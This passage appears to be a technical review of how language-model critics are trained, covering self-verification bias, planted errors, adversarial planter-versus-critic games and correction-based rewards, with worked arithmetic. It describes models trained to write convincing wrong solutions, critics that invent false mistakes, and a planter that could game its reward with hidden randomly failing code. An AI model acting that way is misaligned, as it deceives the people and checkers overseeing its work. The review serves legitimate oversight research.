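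*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for problem difficulty more carefully. In this study, six small vision-language models answered questions about scans and other medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in how readily each model accepts answers and in how convincing its errors are to the models generally.

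All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than wrong answers from others. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. A model that accepts half of the wrong answers from others would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Jin and colleagues also hid the original answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it, as one would expect if the same weakness produces the error and conceals it. A narrower check worked somewhat better. When the second attempt disagreed with the first, they turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image and had the model answer it without seeing either attempt. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

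If shared weaknesses are the problem, a critic should do better when it differs from the actor. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge. They measured the usefulness of a checking model by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

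If an actor is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. For the strongest models, gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the actor, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions more closely resembled the actor's.

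Training models to reason widened this difference, making them better at checking other families' answers but reducing the gain from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have little to gain from a second check because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. This suggests that an error left in a reasoning model's final answer has usually survived the model's own checks, unlike an error planted afterwards.

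All these checkers were ordinary models following a prompt, so the results don't directly show how training on planted errors would affect a critic. There is less evidence on that question. Training on planted errors improved the verdicts of FormalRx-8B, the critic of mathematical translations, by 9.3 points on planted errors but only 3.4 on natural ones. CriticGPT probably shared many of ChatGPT's weaknesses, since both started from the same checkpoint, but its training still helped it find ChatGPT's natural bugs. So a separate critic seems to partly avoid the problem. A critic from a different model family should help more, but none of these studies trained critics from different families on the same planted errors and compared them.

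### Getting closer to natural errors

One approach is to filter planted errors for realism. *RXSynth* (2026), which generates Java programs with bugs, treats realism as a separate requirement from correctness, since a program with a genuine bug can still be a poor training example if the surrounding code looks unrealistic. It cites earlier work in which planted bugs selected for their resemblance to real ones were better training data than a larger unfiltered set. In another case, training on the full set of planted bugs made the model worse.

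Filtering can improve the kinds of error and the surrounding code, but it doesn't ensure that an error falls where the actor is weak. Errors that a model makes by accident are more likely to fall there. Sonwane and colleagues found that the bugs their agent caused while adding features had a more natural mix of kinds than planted ones. A repair model trained on the accidental bugs did 2% better with half as many training examples.

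*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) goes a step further by using the broken code from an agent's failed repairs as new bugs for training. These bugs come from real limits of the agent's ability, so they should occur in contexts where the agent actually makes errors. As with the accidental bugs, somebody would have to describe each error before a critic could train on it. If the weakness that caused an error also keeps the agent from noticing it, the agent is unlikely to describe it well.

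## What happens when an error planter and a critic are trained against each other?

A fixed set of planted errors gets easier as the critic improves, until the critic finds nearly all of them and has little left to learn. Training the error planter as well should prevent this. The planter earns reward for errors the critic misses, and the critic earns reward for errors it finds, so the errors should get harder as both improve. This has partly worked, but it needs a separate check that each planted error is real, and it can make the critic worse if one side is much stronger than the other.

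*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of this setup, built at OpenAI mainly to produce a model whose solutions are easy to check. The model, called the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It earned reward for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for wrong, convincing ones in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In each round, the team trained a verifier on solutions by provers from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against that verifier.

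Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. People with limited time judged its solutions less accurately, and GPT-4 rated its individual steps as more correct. The verifiers also became harder to fool. But a verifier outputs only a score, which doesn't show what is wrong. The method also needs problems with known answers.

The most convincing solution is usually a correct one, so a sneaky prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier could just solve the problem correctly. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave every wrong solution in the sneaky role a higher reward than any correct one, regardless of how convincing either was.

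### One game, step by step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, used a similar game to train a critic that writes critiques. (SPC stands for Self-Play Critic.) The planter and the critic start from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. They play over single steps of mathematical solutions:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and a program picks one step at random.
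2. The planter chooses one of five types of error, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the new one.
4. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to the rewritten step. It writes a short analysis and a verdict on that step.
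5. If the critic calls the step incorrect, it earns +1 and the planter −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are the other way round.

Suppose a solution has reached 2x + 6 = 14 and the next step is 2x = 8. The planter changes that step to 2x = 20. A solver that continues from this step without correcting it will answer x = 10 every time, so the error counts, and the critic has to detect that the step adds 6 to 14 instead of subtracting it.

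The critic also sees unaltered steps from correct solutions, so it can't win by rejecting every step. But its reward depends only on the verdict, so a critic that rejects a faulty step for a bad reason still earns +1.

The rule in step 3 uses a measurement instead of a human label, and it seldom admits a harmless edit. If the solver makes four attempts and a harmless edit leaves its success rate at 75%, the solver fails all four only 0.25⁴ = 0.4% of the time. If an edit cuts the success rate to 30%, the solver fails all four, and the rule admits the edit, 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time.

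However, the rule measures whether a step is harmful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is wrong. It would count a true statement as an error if the statement sent the solver down a dead end, and it would miss a false statement that the solver recovered from. Phan and colleagues found that such recoveries can be common.

### What the critic gained

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on steps that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. ProcessBench supplied 1,700 of each, from solutions by 12 models, so the errors were natural. The PRM800K steps came from GPT models, and the DeltaBench steps came from reasoning models' long chains of thought.

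| | ProcessBench: average | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8% | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| Critic before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

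Accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 76.8% and then to 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o with the same prompt. The second gain is small, about 30 of the 3,400 steps, but training on planted errors clearly helped with natural ones.

On the other two benchmarks, PRM800K and DeltaBench, most of the critic's improvement over the two rounds came from accepting more correct steps. The share of errors it caught rose by only 2.7 points on PRM800K and fell by 11 points on DeltaBench. This is odd, because a game built around increasingly subtle errors should mainly teach a critic to catch more of them. The final critic still rejected a quarter of the correct steps in PRM800K. If one step in twenty were wrong, only about one in seven of its rejections would be right.

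Chen and colleagues also used the critic to supervise a solver. The critic checked each step as the solver wrote it, and the solver replaced rejected steps, making up to five attempts at each. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. This method requires only a verdict on each step, so the results don't show whether the critic's explanations were good.

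### How far it did without human labels

Before the game, Chen and colleagues used PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 solution steps that people marked as correct or incorrect, to prepare both players. The paper says the method eliminates the need for people to label individual steps, but this is true only of the game itself.

The researchers built the planter's training data from pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continued the same solution. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn one into the other, and the planter learned to imitate 13,000 of these transformations. For the critic's training data, a small reasoning model wrote long critiques of labeled steps, and GPT-4o shortened them. The researchers kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

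This preparation added 8.0 points on ProcessBench, and the game added another 6.9. Chen and colleagues don't report a game between untrained players, so it is unclear whether the game would work without the labels. The game also used problems from PRM800K's training set, and it requires their final answers to determine whether the solver has succeeded.

### When one side is too strong

The second round failed at first. Chen and colleagues had the newly trained planter play the newly trained critic, and the planter won only 13.2% of the games. They added the results to the first round's data and trained on the combined data. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, losing most of its gain from the first round.

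They then had the new planter play the original critic instead, and it won 32.5% of the games. Training the original critic on these games and those from the first round produced the version that scored 77.7%.

Some arithmetic shows why a one-sided game teaches less. For each planted error in the first round, Chen and colleagues sampled four critiques and looked for errors that the critic sometimes caught and sometimes missed. If the critic misses each error with probability *m*, independently each time, the chance of getting both outcomes is

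1 − (1 − m)⁴ − m⁴.

The figure is 43% when m = 13.2% and 78% when m = 32.5%. The true figures are probably lower, because a critic's misses tend to cluster on particular errors.

This explains why the critic might learn slowly, but not why it got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, which seems plausible. Half of the critic's training examples were failures, and when a critic seldom fails, those examples cover a narrow range of errors. They had already found that training on pairs of good and bad critiques of the same step worked better than training on unpaired critiques (76.8% against 75.0%).

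Training the planter against an older critic makes the contest more even, but the planter may learn to exploit weaknesses that the current critic no longer has. The published training stops after two rounds, so nobody knows whether this approach would keep working in later rounds.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) kept old planters in use instead. It trained a process reward model, which scores each step but doesn't write critiques. Half of the steps used to train this model were correct, and the other half came from current and past versions of the planter, so that the model would still spot older kinds of error. The planter and the reward model took turns training, each for five updates while the other stayed fixed. Solvers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate with this reward model than with the strongest competing one.

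### Why the planter must do real damage

A planter rewarded only for getting past the critic can easily succeed by changing nothing important, since the critic will correctly accept the step. SPC's planter therefore wins only if the solver fails and the critic accepts the step.

Chen and colleagues tested leaving harmless edits out of the planter's training. This planter learned only from edits that had passed the check in step 3, with those that fooled the critic as good examples and the rest as bad ones.

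| Planter | Edits that make the solver fail | Share of those that the original critic misses | Edits that do both (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 21.5% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| After two rounds | 33.6% | 30.3% | 10.2% |
| After one round without harmless edits | 12.1% | 19.6% | 2.4% |

The planter in the last row was neither rewarded nor penalized for harmless edits. It apparently learned to make its edits less noticeable, and many of them were no longer errors. It produced about half as many useful edits as before the game. Even the fully trained planter wasted nine out of ten attempts, and each attempt requires several runs of the solver.

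SPC gives the planter −1 for a harmless edit and also for a real error that the critic catches. Juneja and colleagues distinguish between them:

| What the planter writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| A wrong step that passes as correct | +1 |
| A wrong step that the other model catches | 0 |
| A step that is still correct | −1 |

Against a strong opponent, SPC's planter receives the same penalty whether it plants an obvious error or none. With Juneja and colleagues' rewards, a planter does better to plant the obvious error, so it keeps practising with real errors. The weak point is their test for wrong steps. A program compares each step with a reference solution by its wording, its names and numbers, and the order of its operations, so it could mark a valid alternative as an error.

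With a suitable reward, a planter can learn to write insidious errors. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains a solver to cope with misleading hints, offers a related example. Its hints typically became half-true continuations of the mathematics that took a tempting shortcut. Hints from a model with 4 billion parameters also significantly lowered the scores of Gemini and GPT models.

### Games that train a repairer instead

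Most related games train a model to repair errors or to reason correctly despite them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model plants bugs in software projects and repairs them. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, stronger model as a teacher. In GASP, the method from *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), a model corrupts its own reasoning and recovers from it. The Critic-Discernment Game, from *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), plants the errors in critiques rather than in answers.

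| Game | Evidence that an error is real | What the training is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games | The final answer is wrong | A prover with checkable solutions, and a verifier that gives scores |
| SPC | The solver stops reaching the right answer | A critic |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | Tests fail | A repairer |
| SWE-growth | Tests fail | A repairer |
| GASP | The final answer becomes wrong | A solver that repairs faulty reasoning |
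| Critic-Discernment Game | The criticised answer was right | A solver that can resist a false critique |

A repairer doesn't have to explain what was wrong, so success at repair is only indirect evidence about critics. But the planter's task is much the same whether it trains against a repairer or a critic.

**Self-Play SWE-RL.** A single model with 32 billion parameters plays both roles. As the planter, it breaks a project's code and then weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the repairer, it sees the missing tests as a description of what the code should do, and makes eight attempts at a repair. If a share *s* of them succeed, the planter's reward is

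1 − 1.8 × s,

provided that some attempts succeed and some fail. If all succeed or all fail, the reward is −0.8, and a bug that doesn't pass a set of automatic checks earns −1. One success in eight is therefore worth 0.775 and four are worth 0.1.

The planter would do best with bugs that the repairer almost never fixes, but aiming too low is risky, because eight failures out of eight earn −0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward is

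1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This is highest when p is about 0.26 (the paper puts the optimum at around 0.2), so the planter should end up planting bugs that the repairer fixes roughly a quarter of the time.

The trained model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. But rewarding the planter for difficulty added almost nothing, since a version that rewarded it only for passing the checks did nearly as well. This is perhaps because a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the planter to learn what makes a bug hard.

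The instructions mattered more. When the prompt just asked for a bug, the planter fell into making one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, which gave the worst results. Telling it to delete large pieces of code worked better, and mixing such deletions with reversals of past changes to the project worked best.

*Self-Play SWE-RL* also warns that a planter could add well-hidden code that fails at random three times in four, which would earn it the ideal reward indefinitely while the repairer learned nothing. A planter could also keep producing one type of problem. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, for example, the planter can just keep adding digits. The paper therefore recommends basing the planter's work on varied real code and not training it too far from its original instructions. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), which plants misreadings of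 task descriptions, provides some evidence that narrowing happens in practice, as its generator's output became less varied over the rounds.

**SWE-growth.** Liang and colleagues found that most bugs from this kind of self-play were too hard to learn from. They examined 63 bugs with four repair attempts each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so 79.4% of the groups of attempts had no difference in outcome for GRPO to learn from.

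A stronger teacher model, which doesn't change during training, then tried the 47 unsolved bugs and repaired 17 of them at least once. In the full method, the student imitates the teacher's repairs if the teacher succeeds in at least half of its attempts. The student then tries again, and bugs that it repairs in some attempts but not others go into reinforcement learning if the teacher still does better. The planter earns reward when one of its bugs is suitable for either kind of training. It earns nothing for an impossible bug, because the teacher can't repair it.

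| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

The last two rows suggest that choosing suitable bugs helps beyond the benefit of having a teacher. The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student overall. With a teacher that solved slightly fewer problems than the student, the student still improved from 195 to 208 out of 688. Liang and colleagues didn't train a critic, but the same filter could work for one. It would keep planted errors that a fixed critic can find and the critic in training can't yet.

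In **GASP**, Li and colleagues start with a problem that the model solves reliably and cut off one of its correct solutions partway through. Acting as a "polluter", the model rewrites the next tenth or so of the solution to include a mistake. The same model then continues from the corrupted text as the solver. The solver gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, and the polluter gets 1 if it is wrong. Harmless edits need no separate check, because the solver will normally still get the right answer and the polluter will get no reward.

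At first the solver hardly ever recovers. If it recovers once in 200 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has only a 27% chance of containing a success. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the original and the corrupted text side by side and ask for a short correction. The model then learns to produce that correction from the corrupted text alone.

Several versions of Qwen3-8B were compared on two tests. One measured how often the model reached the right answer after GPT-5 had corrupted its reasoning. The other required the model to find and explain the first mistake in a given solution, which is a critic's job.

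| Training | Right answer after corruption | First mistake found and explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Game without the corrections | 34.4% | 28.7% |
| Corrections, with an untrained polluter | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Corrections, with GPT-5 as the polluter | 83.0% | 68.5% |
| Full method | 85.7% | 72.7% |

A repairer can evidently become a better critic without being rewarded for its critiques. Training the polluter also made a large difference, but using GPT-5 as the polluter worked almost as well. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the polluter's skill rather than from its adapting to the repairer.

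The trained model was much worse at correcting its own errors. Qwen3-8B recovered from 98.7% of GPT-5's corruptions after training, on problems it could reliably solve. When Li and colleagues showed it its own wrong answers, it corrected 10.7%, up from 4.2% before training. The comparison exaggerates the gap because those problems were harder for the model, but the result fits the other evidence that models struggle to detect their own errors.

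In the Critic-Discernment Game, a solver answers a mathematics problem and a critic responds. A helpful critic responds to wrong answers by pointing out the mistake without correcting it, and a misleading critic responds to right answers by inventing a mistake. The solver isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to revise. The solver is rewarded for ending with the right answer, the helpful critic for a successful correction, and the misleading critic for making the solver abandon a right answer.

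The game thus trains the misleading critic to report problems that don't exist and the solver to ignore them. Llama-3.1-8B got better at checking its own answers after the full game, but it got worse overall when either critic was removed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver trained with only one kind of critic may come to rely on critiques too much or disregard them.

A weak opponent was a problem in this game too. After one round, the solver's success against the original misleading critic rose from 24.0% to 56.3%, but its accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed. After a second round, against a better-trained misleading critic, its accuracy on MATH500 was 51.7%, up from 49.4% originally. Wang and colleagues also trained the helpful critic in every round but tested it only inside the game. The solver corrected more of its wrong answers there, but because the solver and the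 helpful critic improved together, this doesn't show how much of the gain came from better critiques.

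## How is a critique rewarded by the correction it leads to?

With a correction reward, a critic can also learn from natural errors that nobody has recorded, as long as the revised answer can be checked automatically. The critic reads a question *x* and an answer *y* and writes a critique *c*. The actor reads all three and writes a revised answer *y′*. The critic's reward is 1 if *y′* passes the check and 0 otherwise.

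For any one question and answer, the critic's average reward is the sum, over every critique it might write, of

P(critic writes c) × P(y′ passes, given c).

The actor's parameters are frozen during training, so the second probability is fixed for each critique. The critic can increase its reward only by writing useful critiques more often. The reward can be computed without anyone knowing what was wrong with the original answer or reading the critique.

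### Early versions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger that they couldn't retrain. One task was to sort a list of words alphabetically. The reward was graded rather than all-or-nothing:

reward = 1 − (words to insert, delete or replace) ÷ (length of the longer list).

If the right answer is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revised list leaves out "mug", one insertion would fix it, so the critic's reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

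The critic first learned by imitation, from lists in which a program had planted errors such as a missing or repeated word. After this training, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the test lists correctly on its own, but only 38.9% after revising its answers in response to the critiques. Akyürek and colleagues note that the planted errors did not necessarily resemble GPT-3's. Further training with PPO on the correction reward raised the figure to 66.1%, but GPT-3 did about as well (65.9%) when the only feedback was "Improve the answer". Both results were well below the 75.9% it reached with accurate critiques.

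In *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), the actor is an agent that can attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, a model with 7 billion parameters writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The reward is

score of the next attempt − score of this attempt.

A frozen agent might do better the second time by luck. Yao and colleagues therefore relied on the agent's low sampling temperature, which makes its behaviour less random, so that most of the difference between attempts comes from the reflection. With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 84% with an untrained model's reflections to 100% with the trained model's. The gains were much smaller on questions that required searching Wikipedia (50% to 54%) and on web shopping (35% to 36%).

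### How CTRL trains a critic

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces CTRL, gives the fullest account of the correction reward. The task is competitive programming, and the answer check runs a program against unit tests. The critic and the actor both start from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changes only the critic. The training set has 18,820 problems.

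Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In one example, a program should check that every odd position in a list holds an odd number. According to the critique, the program also requires every even position to hold an even number. It would therefore reject the list 5, 1, 4 (counting positions from 0), although the only odd position holds an odd number, 1. The critique suggests checking the odd positions directly and gives the verdict "incorrect".

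An untrained model seldom writes critiques this useful. If almost every critique fails, GRPO has nothing to compare, so Xie and colleagues begin with a stage of imitation. They run the tests on a program and give the model a hint based on the results:

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| The program passes every test | It is correct, so brief positive feedback is best |
| It fails every test | It is entirely wrong, so suggest a fresh start |
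| It passes some tests | The input of a failed test, the expected output and the actual output |
| It crashes | The code responsible and the error message |

The model writes a critique with this hint in view. A filter removes critiques that mention the hint, and the model then learns to produce the rest from the problem and the program alone. The test results supply the knowledge the model lacks, so creating the examples doesn't require a human critic or a stronger model.

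The second stage uses the correction reward:

1. The actor writes four programs for each problem.
2. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, without seeing any test results.
3. The actor revises the program once in response to each critique.
4. The tests run on each revised program. The critique earns 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and makes the successful critiques more likely.

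### Why the reward is noisy

The reward depends partly on chance, because the critic samples a critique and the actor then samples a revision. A good critique can get a reward of 0 if the actor makes a new mistake, and a useless one can get a reward of 1 if the actor happens to fix the bug without its help.

Suppose the revision passes 60% of the time after critique A and 30% of the time after critique B. With one revision each, A gets a higher reward than B 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, B gets a higher reward 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, and they tie in the other 46% of cases. A's average reward is higher, but training needs many comparisons to detect this.

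Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the noise made its value model's predictions unstable. The value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished critique, which here means predicting whether a program that doesn't exist yet will pass its tests. They also argue that it's hard to tell which words earned the reward, because a critique's quality depends on the whole text, including how accurate, complete and constructive it is. GRPO avoids the unstable predictions because it has no value model.

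Akyürek and colleagues, however, got their best results from PPO. Their graded reward may be the reason, since a score of 0.75 carries more information than a pass or a fail. Their critiques were also short, often a single sentence such as "The word mug is missing", so there was less doubt about which words mattered.

Another remedy is to have the actor revise each answer several times and average the results. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight revisions per critique when training critics of mathematical solutions. In the example above, A would then score higher 84% of the time and B 7%, but the actor would have to write eight times as many revisions.

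### What the critic gained

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor. They also counted how often revision repaired a wrong program or broke a correct one. All the figures are shares of all problems:

| Feedback for the actor | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
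| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique by the untrained model, with test results in view | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critique after stage one | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Two rounds of critique after both stages | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| Three rounds of critique after both stages | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

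For one round with the fully trained critic, the accounting is

7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

The trained critic did as well as the untrained model did with the test results in front of it. It also did better than GPT-4o, whose critiques raised the same actor to 10.67%. (It helped GPT-4o as an actor too.)

The critic from stage one repaired many more programs than the untrained model did, but it also broke many. Repairs added 3.52 percentage points to the initial accuracy of 7.88% and breakages removed 3.03, which left accuracy at about 8.36%, the same as with the untrained model. Since only 7.88% of the first programs were correct, the critic's feedback broke 38% of the correct ones. The hints may explain this. The model learned to write about specific failures shown in the test results. Without those results, it had no evidence for the failures it described, and a confident critique of a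 correct program can lead the actor to break it.

Reinforcement learning gained 1.21 points by repairing more incorrect programs and 2.18 points by breaking fewer correct ones, so nearly two thirds of its benefit came from leaving correct programs intact. It hardly changed the verdicts, whose F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, was 61.2% before training, 68.6% after stage one and 69.1% after reinforcement learning in stage two. The second stage therefore seems to have improved the advice more than the verdicts. Xi and colleagues found that this kind of reward can still upset the balance between repairing and breaking programs by making critics too cautious or too aggressive.

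These results depend on a small number of programs. The percentages are consistent with a test of 165 problems run five times, or 825 attempts. If the test was run that way, 65 of the first programs were correct, and one round with the trained critic fixed 39 incorrect programs and broke 7 correct ones.

The gains were smaller on easier problems:

| Benchmark | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Trained critic, five rounds |
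|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.88% | 8.36% | 11.76% | 16.24% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.14% | 33.21% | 33.39% |
| MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.83% | 78.84% | 78.68% |

On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, revising programs with the untrained critic's critiques fixed 3.49% of them and broke another 3.49%, for no net gain. Revising with the trained critic's critiques fixed fewer (2.43%) but broke only 1.43%, for a net gain of one percentage point.

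The overall change in accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers a model fixed and how many right ones it broke. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with a published result in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 arithmetic word problems and went from 191 right to 183. It might have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. The total would be the same, but in the first case the model needs to get better at fixing errors, while in the second it needs to stop changing correct answers to wrong ones.

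Training the critic also led the actor to make larger revisions. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the original and revised programs had an average similarity of 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 with the untrained one. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% without a critique to 16.6% with one. A program that times out fails the test, so the reward discouraged timeouts, but evidently not enough to prevent the increase.

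### A model of repeated revision

CTRL trains the critic on a single round, but a user can run the loop again on the revised program. Xie and colleagues describe each round with two numbers, the chance *k* of keeping a correct answer and the chance *q* of repairing a wrong one. The formula for accuracy after a single revision then applies to every round, with *k* in place of 1 − *p*:

a × k + (1 − a) × q.

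For a strong critic, they set k = 0.9 and q = 0.3 and start with 10% of answers correct. The first round gives

0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36,

and the second gives

0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.324 + 0.192 = 0.516.

For a weak critic, with k = 0.7 and q = 0.15, accuracy rises from 10% to 20.5% and then to 26.3%. If k and q are equal, the new answer is equally likely to be right whether the previous one was right or wrong, so revising is no better than starting again.

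Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out where this process ends. After enough rounds, accuracy settles at

q ÷ (1 − k + q),

and each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. The limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% for the strong critic and 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 33% for the weak one. It doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so repeated use of the weak critic would drag an actor that begins at 50% down to 33%.

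The model assumes that k and q stay the same in every round. CTRL's results allow a rough check. After one round, the critic had kept 89.2% of the correct programs and repaired 5.13% of the wrong ones. Using those two figures for later rounds gives the following predictions:

| Rounds | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% (used for the fit) | 11.8% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 15.2% |
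| 5 | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The prediction is close for two rounds and far too high for five. One likely reason is that some programs are easier to repair than others. Suppose 20 of 100 wrong programs have a 50% chance of repair in each round and the other 80 have no chance. On average, the first round repairs 10 of the 100 and the second repairs about 5 of the remaining 90, so the repair rate falls from 10% to under 6% even though neither the critic nor the actor has changed. CTRL also stops revising once the critic judges a program correct, so a wrong program that the critic accepts stays wrong.

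Yang, Zhang and colleagues report a much better fit over five rounds, using eight models and eight datasets. Their models answered each question again with the previous answer in view, without a separate critic. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), by contrast, revisions after the first added almost nothing on multiple-choice questions. That result is also consistent with the model, in which accuracy reaches its limit almost immediately when k and q are nearly equal.

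The two chances also depend on the questions and on what the actor reads, as Reitich shows. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received material that another model had written about the task, it broke 100. A developer therefore has to measure k and q on the tasks in question to know whether another round will help.

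Reitich also gives a rule for when one round helps:

q > (1 − k) × a ÷ (1 − a).

The last factor, a ÷ (1 − a), is 0.09 on CodeContests, where the actor starts at 7.88%, so the critic from stage one could ruin 38% of the correct programs without lowering the total. The factor is 3.5 on MBPP+ and 19 for an actor that is right 95% of the time. With that last actor, a critic that breaks more than one correct answer in 19 does net harm even if it helps repair every wrong one.

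### What the method costs and what it replaces

Every critique in CTRL's second stage needs a revision and a test run before it can earn a reward. Training made two passes over the data, which comes to

18,820 problems × 4 programs × 8 critiques × 2 passes = about 1.2 million critiques,

with as many revisions and test runs. People could not have judged critiques on this scale. At the fifty minutes that OpenAI's contractors took to write a review, writing 1.2 million of them would take about a million hours.

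Tang and colleagues reduced the cost by adding the correction reward late. Their critic trained for 600 steps on a verdict reward, which needs no revisions, and then for 300 steps on both rewards. A step in the second phase can involve up to 128 solutions × 8 critiques × 8 revisions = 8,192 revisions. To see whether this was worth it, they trained another critic on the verdict reward alone for all 900 steps. The figures are the actor's accuracy after one round of critique and revision:

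| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Correction reward added for the last 300 steps | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The correction reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points to what the less compute-intensive reward had achieved. Imitation alone had raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, to only 15.0%, even though the critic's verdicts there were right 81% of the time.

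A smaller experiment gave mixed results. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only 528 training examples to teach a formal-proof model to list what a program must do and where a draft falls short. On LiveCodeBench, the actor solved 36.6% of the problems with the untrained critic, 35.4% after the critic's imitation training and 39.4% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues consider BigCodeBench the cleaner test, because the training problems came from earlier versions of LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, reinforcement learning added only one solved problem out of 148. The critic was also rewarded for resembling a teacher model's critiques and for scoring well with a GPT-5.2 judge, so the correction reward may not account for all of these gains.

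Like Yao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reward improvement by subtracting the draft's score from the revised program's score. This subtraction has no effect with GRPO, because all the critiques in a group concern the same draft. The same number is subtracted from every reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Zhang and colleagues' partial credit for passing some of the tests is more useful, because it can distinguish between critiques even when none of the revised programs passes every test.

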